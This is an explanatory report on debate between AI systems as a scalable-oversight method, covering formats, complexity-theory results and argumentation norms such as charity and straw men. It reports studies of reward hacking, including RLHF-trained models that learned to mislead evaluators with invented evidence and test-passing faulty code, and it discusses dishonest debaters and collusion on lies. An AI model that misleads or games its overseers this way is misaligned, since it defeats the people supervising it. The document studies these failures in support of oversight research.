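# Debate between AI systems as a method of oversight, and what debaters owe their opponents

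## What AI debate is, and what charity in argument means

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisor. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system the judge picks earns the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

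Debate before a judge also raises the question of how arguers should treat their opponents, which is familiar from courts and philosophy seminars. Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should, discusses this question mainly under the name of charity.

### Why human ratings stop being reliable

A standard way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then shifts the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This method depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard for them to perform, but they can easily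 recognise success. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for raters to see, so their ratings reflect only how good the answer looks.

Training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, these evaluators approved more outputs, by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run. The models were small and the evaluators hurried,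 so the exact figures do not carry over to current systems. But nobody had asked the models to mislead, and the effect needs only raters with predictable weaknesses and a training process that rewards approval.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the same drift when a language model supplies the ratings, and they also consider it worst when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. This is usually called reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task.

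Debate starts from the observation that a rater who would never find a flaw alone may still recognise it once somebody points it out. So one could train a second system to look for flaws. Its reports may also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second may need to answer that reply. Continuing this exchange produces a debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, stress that the scrutiny comes from another superhuman system. A much weaker critic would probably miss the same flaws as the judge.

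### One debate from question to reward

Irving and colleagues explain the procedure with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Suppose the traveller is an American without a passport who leaves in a month, and that Bali is the best choice for her.

Both debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the question and state their answers before they argue. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, though they could have given the same answer. The traveller, who is the judge, leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing further that could change the traveller's mind, she resigns. The traveller reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

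This exchange differs from ordinary conversation in two ways. First, Alice may not change her answer. If she now proposed Hawaii, she ought to lose, because she would be conceding that Alaska was beaten. Second, the debate never lists pros and cons such as beaches or average temperatures. The transcript follows a single line of attack and reply. The method assumes that each debater picked the best move available, so that this one line can stand in for all the arguments the judge did not hear. Irving and colleagues support that assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, but it requires strong debaters.

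Debaters can take turns or speak simultaneously. If they take turns, nobody can reply to the last speech. If they speak simultaneously, each debater writes its speech having seen only the previous rounds. This makes the game symmetric, though Irving and colleagues warn that it may also make the game noisier or harder to learn.

The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains only what the other loses. In training, a single model plays both sides, which is called self-play, and the kind of speech that wins becomes more likely in later games. As Alice improves, Bob faces a harder opponent and has to improve too. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one model acts both as a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which attacks the solution. A weaker judge model, which stays unchanged during training, votes eight times. If six votes go to the generator, it gets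 a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the system can give users its answer without a debate. They also expect a model of the human judge to decide most training debates, since human time is expensive.

### Who chooses the side

Alice picked Alaska herself. Much of the experimental work takes that choice away, and the formats differ mainly on this point.

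In *assigned-side debate*, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. Alice must argue for Alaska even if everything she knows favours Bali. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes a version in which the reward depends on the judge's confidence, so if the judge is 75 per cent confident in one answer, its defender gains a little and the opponent loses a little. A listener objected that people seeking the truth seldom ask anyone to defend a claim they disbelieve, and suggested peer review as a better model. Bowman replied that one should not assume a language model will pick the side its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

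For real training, Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to choose their sides, so that the rules never reward anyone specifically for fooling the judge. But in their own experiment they assigned one player to be honest and one to lie, because an honest player who beats every liar shows that honesty is the best strategy. Assigning sides is therefore a sensible way to test the game, but a more doubtful way to train a system that is meant to be honest.

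*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compromise called *open debate*. One debater chooses its answer and the other is assigned the opposite one. If Alice chooses Bali, Bob has to argue for Alaska. One debater still defends the wrong answer in every debate, but the judge now faces the errors a model makes when it is free to choose, which are the kind that matter in practice.

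*Proposer-critic debate* does not require the debaters to disagree. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own answer and a critic then agrees or disagrees with it. If Alice proposes Bali, Bob may agree, and both can win. However, the critic's freedom to agree depends on the reward. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic earns whatever share of the votes the proposer (called the generator) does not get. One of their prompts tells the critic to confirm correct solutions, but a critic that does so and convinces the judge earns nothing.

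In *consultancy*, the usual baseline, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can ask it questions. A consultant assigned to argue for Alaska might mention the passport but not the expedited service, which would come up only if the traveller asked. In the common version, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues presents this as a worst case of human feedback, in which the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues object that forced advocacy makes the baseline artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. A claim that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to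 accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Multi-agent debate is a different technique with a similar name. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it as a process in which several models each answer a question, read one another's answers, answer again over a number of rounds, and finally take a majority vote. For example, three models might first answer Bali, Alaska and Bali, then all agree by the last round. The aim is a better group answer, with no weaker judge to protect and no reward for beating an opponent. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the technique's gains to the voting rather than the discussion. The successes and failures of multi-agent debate are weak evidence about debate before a judge.

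### One argument, three readings

Alice objected to Bali because the passport wouldn't arrive in time. Her argument is incomplete because she doesn't say which passport service she has in mind or how certain the delay is. Bob has to decide how to interpret it before he can answer.

Bob might reason that Alice must be thinking of the ordinary passport service, which takes longer than the month that remains, and that there can be no trip without a passport. This reading is charitable because it assumes that Alice has reasons worth stating. According to *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (Stevens, 2021), being charitable means assuming that an opponent's reasons can support their claim, given their own view of the world, and that this view has some merit. Charity does not require Bob to agree with Alice. He supplies the premise she evidently relied on, then refutes her argument by pointing to the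 expedited service.

Or he might tell the judge that Alice thinks foreign travel is never worth the paperwork, and that millions of happy tourists prove her wrong. That is a straw man, an implausibly weak version of the opponent's argument, attacked in place of the real one. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, say that a straw man misrepresents an argument in order to refute it easily. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), add two variants. In the weak man, the critic attacks the worst of several arguments the opponent really gave and acts as if the whole case had been refuted. In the hollow man, the critic invents a silly view and attributes it to an unnamed "some people".

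Bob's attack on the straw man may be flawless as an argument. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) notes that the fault appears only when somebody compares Bob's version of Alice's argument with what she meant. The judge of an AI debate can make that comparison from the transcript, at least when the subject is passports. When the subject is a proof or a large piece of software, the judge may not understand the original argument well enough to notice the substitution, and those are the cases people want debate for.

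Bob's remaining option is to improve Alice's argument. He says that even an expedited passport can be late, and the traveller would then lose the whole trip, whereas Alaska needs no passport. Alice never said this, and the two-week passport service is no longer enough to answer it. Bob has steelmanned her, meaning that he has stated her case in its strongest form, more strongly than she did. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, recommends the practice to law students in similar terms. The Mercatus Center's *Now More Than Ever, We Need Steel-Manning* traces the word's early popularity to the online rationalist movement, a community of programmers centred in the San Francisco Bay Area.

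Steelmanning and charity are easy to confuse because charity has weaker and stronger versions. Stevens distinguishes her own principle from a strong one, which she traces to the philosopher Michael Scriven. Under the strong principle, the interpreter should make the argument as strong as possible, even if that takes considerable reworking. *A New Approach to Charity*, a chapter by the philosopher Trudy Govier, remarks that advocates of steelmanning make the same presumptions as advocates of strong charity. This report uses "charity" in a plainer sense, for trying to understand what the opponent meant, and "steelmanning" for making the best case that anyone could for the opponent's side.

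The phrase "principle of charity" is also used in the philosophy of language, for a different purpose. Govier traces it from Neil Wilson, who introduced it in 1959, to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Their problem was how to translate a wholly unknown language. A translator who knows neither what the speakers believe nor what their words mean has to make an assumption about one of the two, and so assumes that the speakers are mostly right about ordinary things, such as that a ball falls when dropped. Davidson held that this assumption is necessary for understanding anyone at all, rather than a courtesy.

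Unlike a translator and a speaker of an unknown language, arguers already share a language and many background beliefs, as Stevens points out, and the claim they don't share is the one in dispute. Bob assumes only that Alice has a reason for her claim about Bali. If he also had to assume she was right, they would have nothing to debate. So even if Davidson's argument shows that translators need charity, it doesn't show that debaters owe it to each other.

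### Lying, misrepresenting, helping

People who complain that a debater argued "unfairly" or "dishonestly" tend not to separate three questions: whether it lied, whether it misrepresented its opponent, and whether it helped its opponent.

A debater lies when it says something it believes is false, but it can defend a wrong answer without lying. Alice, assigned to argue for Alaska, can say only true things, such as that Alaska is pleasant in summer and that ordinary passports are slow to arrive, and still lead the traveller to the wrong choice.

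Misrepresentation means distorting what the other side said. Bob can get every fact about Bali and passport offices right and still attack a position Alice never took. If he knowingly misquotes her, he is also lying. But if he uses a weak man, answering only her weakest argument, a check for false statements would miss it because she did make that argument and he has said nothing false.

Helping an opponent goes further than either kind of honesty. If Bob refutes the argument Alice made and doesn't mention a better one for her side, he hasn't lied or distorted anything. Helping can even conflict with accuracy. If Bob presents his improved argument as Alice's, he misrepresents her, even though the change is in her favour.

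The basic debate procedure rewards debaters according to the judge's verdict, so this conduct affects their reward only by influencing the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes. That gives Alice a reason to catch Bob's lies and straw men, but Bob still has no reason to offer her the argument about late passports, because he loses if it persuades the traveller.

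## The view that competition makes debaters honest

The case for debate rests on competition between the debaters, not on their goodwill. If one debater says something false, the other earns its reward by exposing it, so a debater that expects exposure does better to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Where it holds, they hope that at equilibrium, when neither debater could gain by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

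Lying in a debate is hard because each lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about a photograph the judge cannot see. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest player says that the centre of a small, thin rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. In informal play the honest side usually won, though Irving and colleagues left formal tests to later work.

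### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

A dispute over a long sum narrows in the same way, and nothing in it is open to interpretation. Irving and colleagues use a harder version, in which Alice claims to know how many prime numbers are below some huge number.

Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, but Alice claims the total is 50,100. The judge has time for only a few additions. Bob disputes the total, so Alice must state one total for the first 512 numbers and another for the last 512, and the judge checks that the two add up to 50,100. The true figures are 24,000 and 26,000. Alice cannot give both, because they add up to 50,000. She might say 24,000 and 26,100, or spread the error and say 24,060 and 26,040. At least one of her two totals must be wrong, and Bob can say which. Alice then has to split that half of the list in the same way.

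After ten halvings, the disputed stretch has shrunk from 1,024 numbers to one, and Alice is claiming, for example, that the 700th number is 147. The judge looks at the list, finds 47, and Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, whereas adding up the list would have taken 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers would need only twenty halvings.

The procedure also protects Alice if her total is right, because she can then give the right total for every half that Bob picks, and the last number will match the list. Whichever debater is right can therefore win no matter what the other does, so Alice's best opening is the true total.

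Bob needs to attack only one half, even if both are wrong. Irving and colleagues make this a general rule, so a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. In competitive debating, speakers instead lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues' rule keeps debates short, and it is sound for the sum because an error in either half makes the total wrong. It is less sound when an opponent gives several separate reasons for a conclusion, because the conclusion may still hold if the weakest reason fails. Attacking only that reason and claiming victory is the weak man fallacy. Irving and colleagues see a related difficulty with cases built from many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that this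 needs testing, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. By convention, a method is feasible if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A running time that doubles with every extra item soon becomes impractical. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a feasible algorithm and ask which questions it can settle with the debaters' help.

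Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions that are feasible to solve, the class P. If one debater offers evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are feasible to check, the class NP. For example, a judge who could not fill in a giant sudoku can still check a completed one. With an opponent, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. With a third move, it becomes whether she has an opening that leaves her a good answer to each of his replies, and so on. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes.

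One such problem is working out which player should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. There are too many possible games to check, but a novice can watch two perfect players play one and count the score. Another is counting the primes among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits. There are more than 10³⁰ of these numbers, but if two debaters disagree about the count, they can halve the disputed range 100 times to reach a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

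The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its own rule, and it lets us choose that algorithm to suit the problem, which we cannot do with people. It gives no guarantee about debaters that play almost perfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, and they admit that this hope is far from a solid argument. They describe the complexity results as "analogies only", and conclude from them that, in theory, the system need not be as limited as its judge.

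A theorem from 1992 shows that a single untrusted prover, without an opponent, can convince a feasible judge of any true answer in PSPACE. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this theorem needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form. Supervising AI involves questions that can only be settled by asking a person, such as whether a passage in a legal contract is correct. Theorists model the person as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. The single-prover theorem fails when the computation consults an oracle, but the two-debater theorem still holds, so competition makes up for the fact that nobody can write human judgement down as a program.

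Chen and colleagues nevertheless construct single-prover protocols for some cases, chiefly computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the judge can rely on spot checks. They do this because they doubt debate itself, which in their view assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

### The 2018 experiment

Long before language models could argue well, Irving and colleagues tested a small debate game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed, one at a time. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the liar could deceive only by choosing which true pixels to show.

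With six random pixels, the judge recognised the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. Because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine false digits and counted a success with any of them as a win for the liar.

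The liar had to name its digit at the start. Without that rule, it could win through any mistake by the judge, and the honest side won only 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. At four pixels, then, most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a digit. Many of the lies that succeeded despite the rule passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

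The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and nobody had trained them to debate. The experiment therefore shows that honesty had the advantage under strong play in a very small setting. It provides no evidence about whether training would make debaters honest.

### Cross-examination, step by step

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may have to carry out an exponentially long computation, which no real system can do, before it can defend the result. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement for a narrower range of problems. Its protocols are doubly efficient, meaning that the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. A dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power.

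One of their examples is a long contract drafted by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, correctness is a matter of human judgement, and having experts read every draft in full would be far too expensive. Suppose everyone agrees on a procedure that would settle whether the contract is sound, and some of its steps require human judgement. Alice first carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Bob then names one step whose result he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and redoes that step, asking a person if necessary. Alice wins if the step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

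An honest Alice only has to carry out the procedure once and record each step, so Bob has no false step to find. An honest Bob carries out the same procedure and names the first place where his record differs from hers. If her final answer is false, the records must differ somewhere, because a record that starts from the right input and contains only correct steps ends in the right answer. An honest debater doesn't have to anticipate the opponent's tricks, so extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest one. If the procedure has *T* steps, each honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*.

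Another rule, called cross-examination, lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, much as a detective questions witnesses in separate rooms. This is easy with language models, since one can remove the earlier messages from the context.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for uncertain judgements. They imagine a researcher reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she considers its method clearly flawed. She must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75 per cent. Bob can accept her estimate or stop the debate. If he stops it, a group of raters judges the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 per cent.

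This version works well only if the final result is not too sensitive to small shifts in the individual judgements. A constant, *K*, measures this sensitivity, and the number of human judgements required grows with the square of *K*. That number is constant only in the sense that longer procedures don't increase it. With the figures printed in the protocol, even *K* = 1 would require about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, although a computer-checked version of the proof has different constants.

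The results cover only problems where a sufficiently patient person could check the entire written record. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are sound. Outside these limits, debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot find with a feasible amount of effort.

### How little the judge has to read

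In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much work the judge must do. They define debate query complexity as the number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to be sure of the right verdict.

The dispute over 1,024 numbers shows why the judge can read so little. Bob chose between two halves ten times, and those ten choices form a binary address for one place in the list. If Alice wrote down all her subtotals in advance, Bob could give an address straight away. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's address and the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes log₂ *s* + 3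 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

Their main theorem extends this to every problem that efficient debate can decide. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is optimistic, because 20 is the minimum. Their upper bound also depends on the size of the judge's checking procedure and could be several times higher. Each query reads one bit, and the result assumes a judge that never misreads and debaters with unlimited computing power. Their list of open problems includes debaters with limited computing power and questions that call for human value judgements.

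In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study debaters with limited power. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them do. If the majority is really against her, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate enough times raises that chance as close to certainty as anyone likes.

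If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one error would overturn the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses. With this rule, each debater's best strategy on every question is to play honestly and correctly, whatever the other does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, gave a weaker guarantee. Bob had a winning strategy against any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but it could depend on hers in complicated ways, and the guarantee held only on average over many questions. The new rule's drawback is that Alice cannot defend a true claim that rests on 50 of the 99 papers. Li and colleagues consider this kind of restriction natural for arguments built on fuzzy human judgement. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human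 judgement purely as a black box.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

The theorems describe debaters who already know how the judge will rule. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debate is meant to train models, and that there can be a winning strategy that no learner can find. They also think AI systems are more likely to surpass people mainly by having learned facts about the world that people have not than by having more computing power. If so, a theory of debate should be about learning.

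Irving and colleagues had already worried that two debaters might both become honest during training, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encountered any. Lying could then win debates again for a while.

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers each question and argues for its answer, and a responder argues against it. Both see the judge's verdict but never learn the true answer. They know a set of rules that the judge might follow, but not which one it uses.

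Suppose first that each debater minimises the number of rounds it could lose in the worst case. Some arguments are unanswerable, so in the worst case the responder loses every round whatever it does, and all its strategies count as equally good, including conceding every time. In a small example with two answers and two arguments, the proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with a false answer that such a responder never challenges. The proposer then keeps winning, so it never changes its answer. Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting the unanswerable rounds against the responder, which limits the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

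They then give an example where rivals can be wrong in half of all rounds even with the improved scoring, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. This is weaker evidence against competition than it sounds. In the example, the debaters know the right answers to all questions but one from the start. They can't learn which argument the judge will accept for each known answer, so the proposer can guarantee a win in only half the rounds. A proposer that keeps guessing at the remaining question also wins half the time, so it counts as optimal although it never learns. A proposer that guesses once and then remembers the judge's verdict meets the same standard and makes at most one mistake. The theorem therefore shows that the standard for optimal play is too weak to guarantee learning, but not that rivalry prevents it.

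Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers should explore training with cooperating debaters, who share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. But a trainer has no direct way to reward that goal, since the true answers stay hidden. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea for a similar reason. Without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

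The results on faulty judges are more troubling, and they apply to cooperating debaters too. If debaters would make *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, then *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. A judge that is only occasionally wrong could therefore leave debaters wrong much more often, whereas in ordinary online learning the learner's error rate can fall to the rate of faulty feedback.

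### What "honest" means in the theorems

In the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which is typical, a protocol prescribes a strategy for each debater and must meet two conditions. If the right answer is yes, Alice must be likely to win by following her strategy, whatever Bob does (completeness). If the right answer is no, the same must be true of Bob, whatever Alice does (soundness). The "honest" debater is simply the one who follows the prescribed strategy in defence of the right answer.

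In these theorems, "honest" means correct, regardless of what the debater believes. A debater that makes a sincere mistake in its calculation does not count as honest, but one that is willing to lie does if it tells the truth because the truth wins.

The difference matters to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its alignment team made training honest AI systems through scalable oversight its initial focus, according to Hilton (2025) in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. AISI's list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes defining honesty as something weaker than correctness. Debate cannot establish an answer to some questions, and for those the current theorems allow it to output anything. AISI would like a guarantee that the model at least gives its best guess. A correct verdict also doesn't show what else the debaters conveyed to the judge, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026)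 point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

None of these theorems requires debaters to interpret each other charitably. In cross-examination, Bob only has to point at a false step. He doesn't restate Alice's argument, supply a missing premise or guess at her reasons, because the rules make her write down every step. He also can't set up a straw man, because the judge reads the disputed step exactly as Alice wrote it, and Bob loses if nothing is wrong with it.

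The reward can even discourage charity. Suppose Alice correctly says that the 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, but misstates the sums of the two halves as 24,100 and 25,900. A charitable opponent would point out the slip and accept the total. But her opponent, Bob, earns more reward by following one of the halves down to a false number and winning, and the judge then rejects a true claim. The theorems allow this because they guarantee only that the debater with the right answer can win if it makes no mistakes.

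All this depends on Alice's argument being completely explicit. In an ordinary-language debate she would leave some of her premises unstated, and Bob would have to work out what she meant before he could say which step was false.

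## What each type of dialogue obliges an arguer to do

What Bob owes Alice depends on the kind of conversation they are having. If they are planning a holiday together, he should mention that even expedited passports can be late. If each is defending an answer before a judge, he may leave her to think of that herself. The standard list of such kinds comes from *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), a book by the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. They define a dialogue type by the situation that starts it, the aim of each participant, and the goal of the exchange as a whole. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, summarises the six types in roughly these terms:

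| Dialogue type | Starting situation | Each participant's aim | Joint goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinion | Persuade the other side | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a claim |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | Co-ordinate goals and actions | Decide on the best available course |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | Get what one most wants | Reach a settlement both can live with |
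| Information-seeking | One side needs information | Acquire or give information | Exchange information |
| Eristic | A personal conflict | Hit out at the opponent | Reveal the deeper basis of the conflict |

A participant's own aim can differ from the joint goal. For example, each negotiator wants the most for their own side, but the negotiation succeeds if both can accept the result.

The list is not complete. Walton adds discovery dialogue, in which the participants do not know at the start which hypothesis they will examine. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven types, including one for checking what another participant believes.

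The topic of an exchange does not settle its type. When Alice and Bob argue over "Where should I go on vacation?", they are engaged in persuasion, even though the question calls for a decision, because the traveller will make that decision. Walton points out that people can engage in persuasion about an action, and discusses similar cases such as a public debate on whether colleges should ban fraternities. The difference affects what Bob has to say, because people who deliberate must share their information and preferences, and nobody starts with a thesis to prove.

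### Persuasion dialogue

In a persuasion dialogue, two people disagree about a claim and each tries to convince the other by argument. Theorists track each participant's commitments, the statements they have asserted or accepted and must stand by until they withdraw them. According to Walton, a participant wins by proving their thesis from premises the other side is committed to. If Alice does not accept that expedited passports take two weeks, Bob cannot use that as a premise against her until he has persuaded her of it from something else she accepts.

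Some commitments are unstated. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) gives the example of a conservative think tank that proposed a vastly expanded national health-care system. Critics inferred from its conservatism that it ought to oppose government services where private firms could provide them. Even if the think tank had never said so, its general position made the inference reasonable enough that it owed the critics an answer, though it could reply that it held a different kind of conservatism. An arguer who suspects a hidden commitment can also ask about it. Bob could ask Alice which passport service she has in mind, if the format gives her a turn to answer.

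Participants may usually withdraw a commitment, and they must do so at once if the other side proves it false. Without this freedom, nobody could change their mind and the disagreement could never end. But *About Old and New Dialectic* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2007) mentions the problem of people who withdraw their commitments at the first sign of trouble, so that their opponents never have a fixed position to argue against.

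Whoever makes a claim must defend it when the other side challenges it, or give it up. This is the burden of proof, and it works at two levels. When the dialogue opens, the participants settle who has to prove what, and to what standard. A criminal prosecutor, for example, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and keeps this burden for the whole trial. During the argument, a smaller burden falls on whoever has just made a claim, so it passes back and forth.

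Walton reports that Hahn and Oaksford doubt the smaller burden is needed. They argue that someone who ignores a challenge risks failing to persuade but breaches no duty. Walton concedes that they have a point, but replies that the burden becomes useful when a third party is listening, because an audience will wonder why anyone would make a claim they cannot defend. If he is right, Alice has to answer Bob mainly because the traveller is watching, and her duty weakens as the traveller pays less attention.

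Participants in a persuasion dialogue don't have to volunteer evidence for the other side. They present only the information that helps to prove their own thesis or disprove their opponent's. Bob's silence about late passports is therefore within the rules.

### Five moves under formal rules

Researchers in AI and law have written such duties down as the rules of a game, and *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main systems. In its running example, Paul and Olga argue about Paul's car. The first five moves show how each move changes what the speakers may do next.

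Paul begins by claiming that his car is safe, and the claim becomes one of his commitments. Olga could concede the claim, claim the opposite or challenge it. She challenges it by asking why the car is safe. Her question commits her to nothing, but Paul now has to give a reason or withdraw the claim. He replies that the car has an airbag, which gives him a second commitment. Olga concedes that it has one, so that becomes one of her commitments too. She then claims that the car is not safe.

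Olga has now claimed that the car is not safe, so if Paul asks why, she must give a reason or withdraw the claim. He cannot demand that she defend the point about the airbag, because she only conceded it, and in Walton and Krabbe's version arguers must defend only what they assert. But he can use that point as an agreed premise in later arguments.

In giving his reason, Paul never said that cars with airbags are usually safe, which is what Olga really disputes. In Walton and Krabbe's system, anyone who gives a reason also commits to the step from that reason to the conclusion. Olga can therefore challenge that step without guessing what Paul had in mind.

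Olga then cites newspaper reports of airbags inflating without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters, so she points instead to the car's high top speed, and he withdraws his claim. Prakken calls a system "pure persuasion" if the outcome depends entirely on the participants' own positions. Under such a system, Olga wins as soon as Paul withdraws.

Prakken warns that these are obligations only in a loose sense. Some protocols let a speaker postpone an answer or ignore an irrelevant challenge. Strictly, a participant's only duty is to make a permitted move on their turn. If the right to challenge were unlimited, Olga could ask "why?" after every reason Paul gave, and the dialogue might never end.

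The rules do not require sincerity either. A commitment is a public position, and Prakken notes that an accused person may defend their innocence while knowing they are guilty. Some systems do restrict what participants may assert based on their beliefs. A "thoughtful" speaker, for example, may assert only what they can support with an argument that holds up against the counterarguments available to them. Enforcing this rule would require inspecting the speaker's beliefs, which a judge who sees only the transcript cannot do.

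### Inquiry

The participants in an inquiry want to find out whether a claim is true, and they need not start on opposite sides. They may end up proving the claim, disproving it, or showing that there isn't enough evidence to do either. They share the burden of proof, and the standard of proof is high because they want to settle the matter so firmly that nobody has to reopen it.

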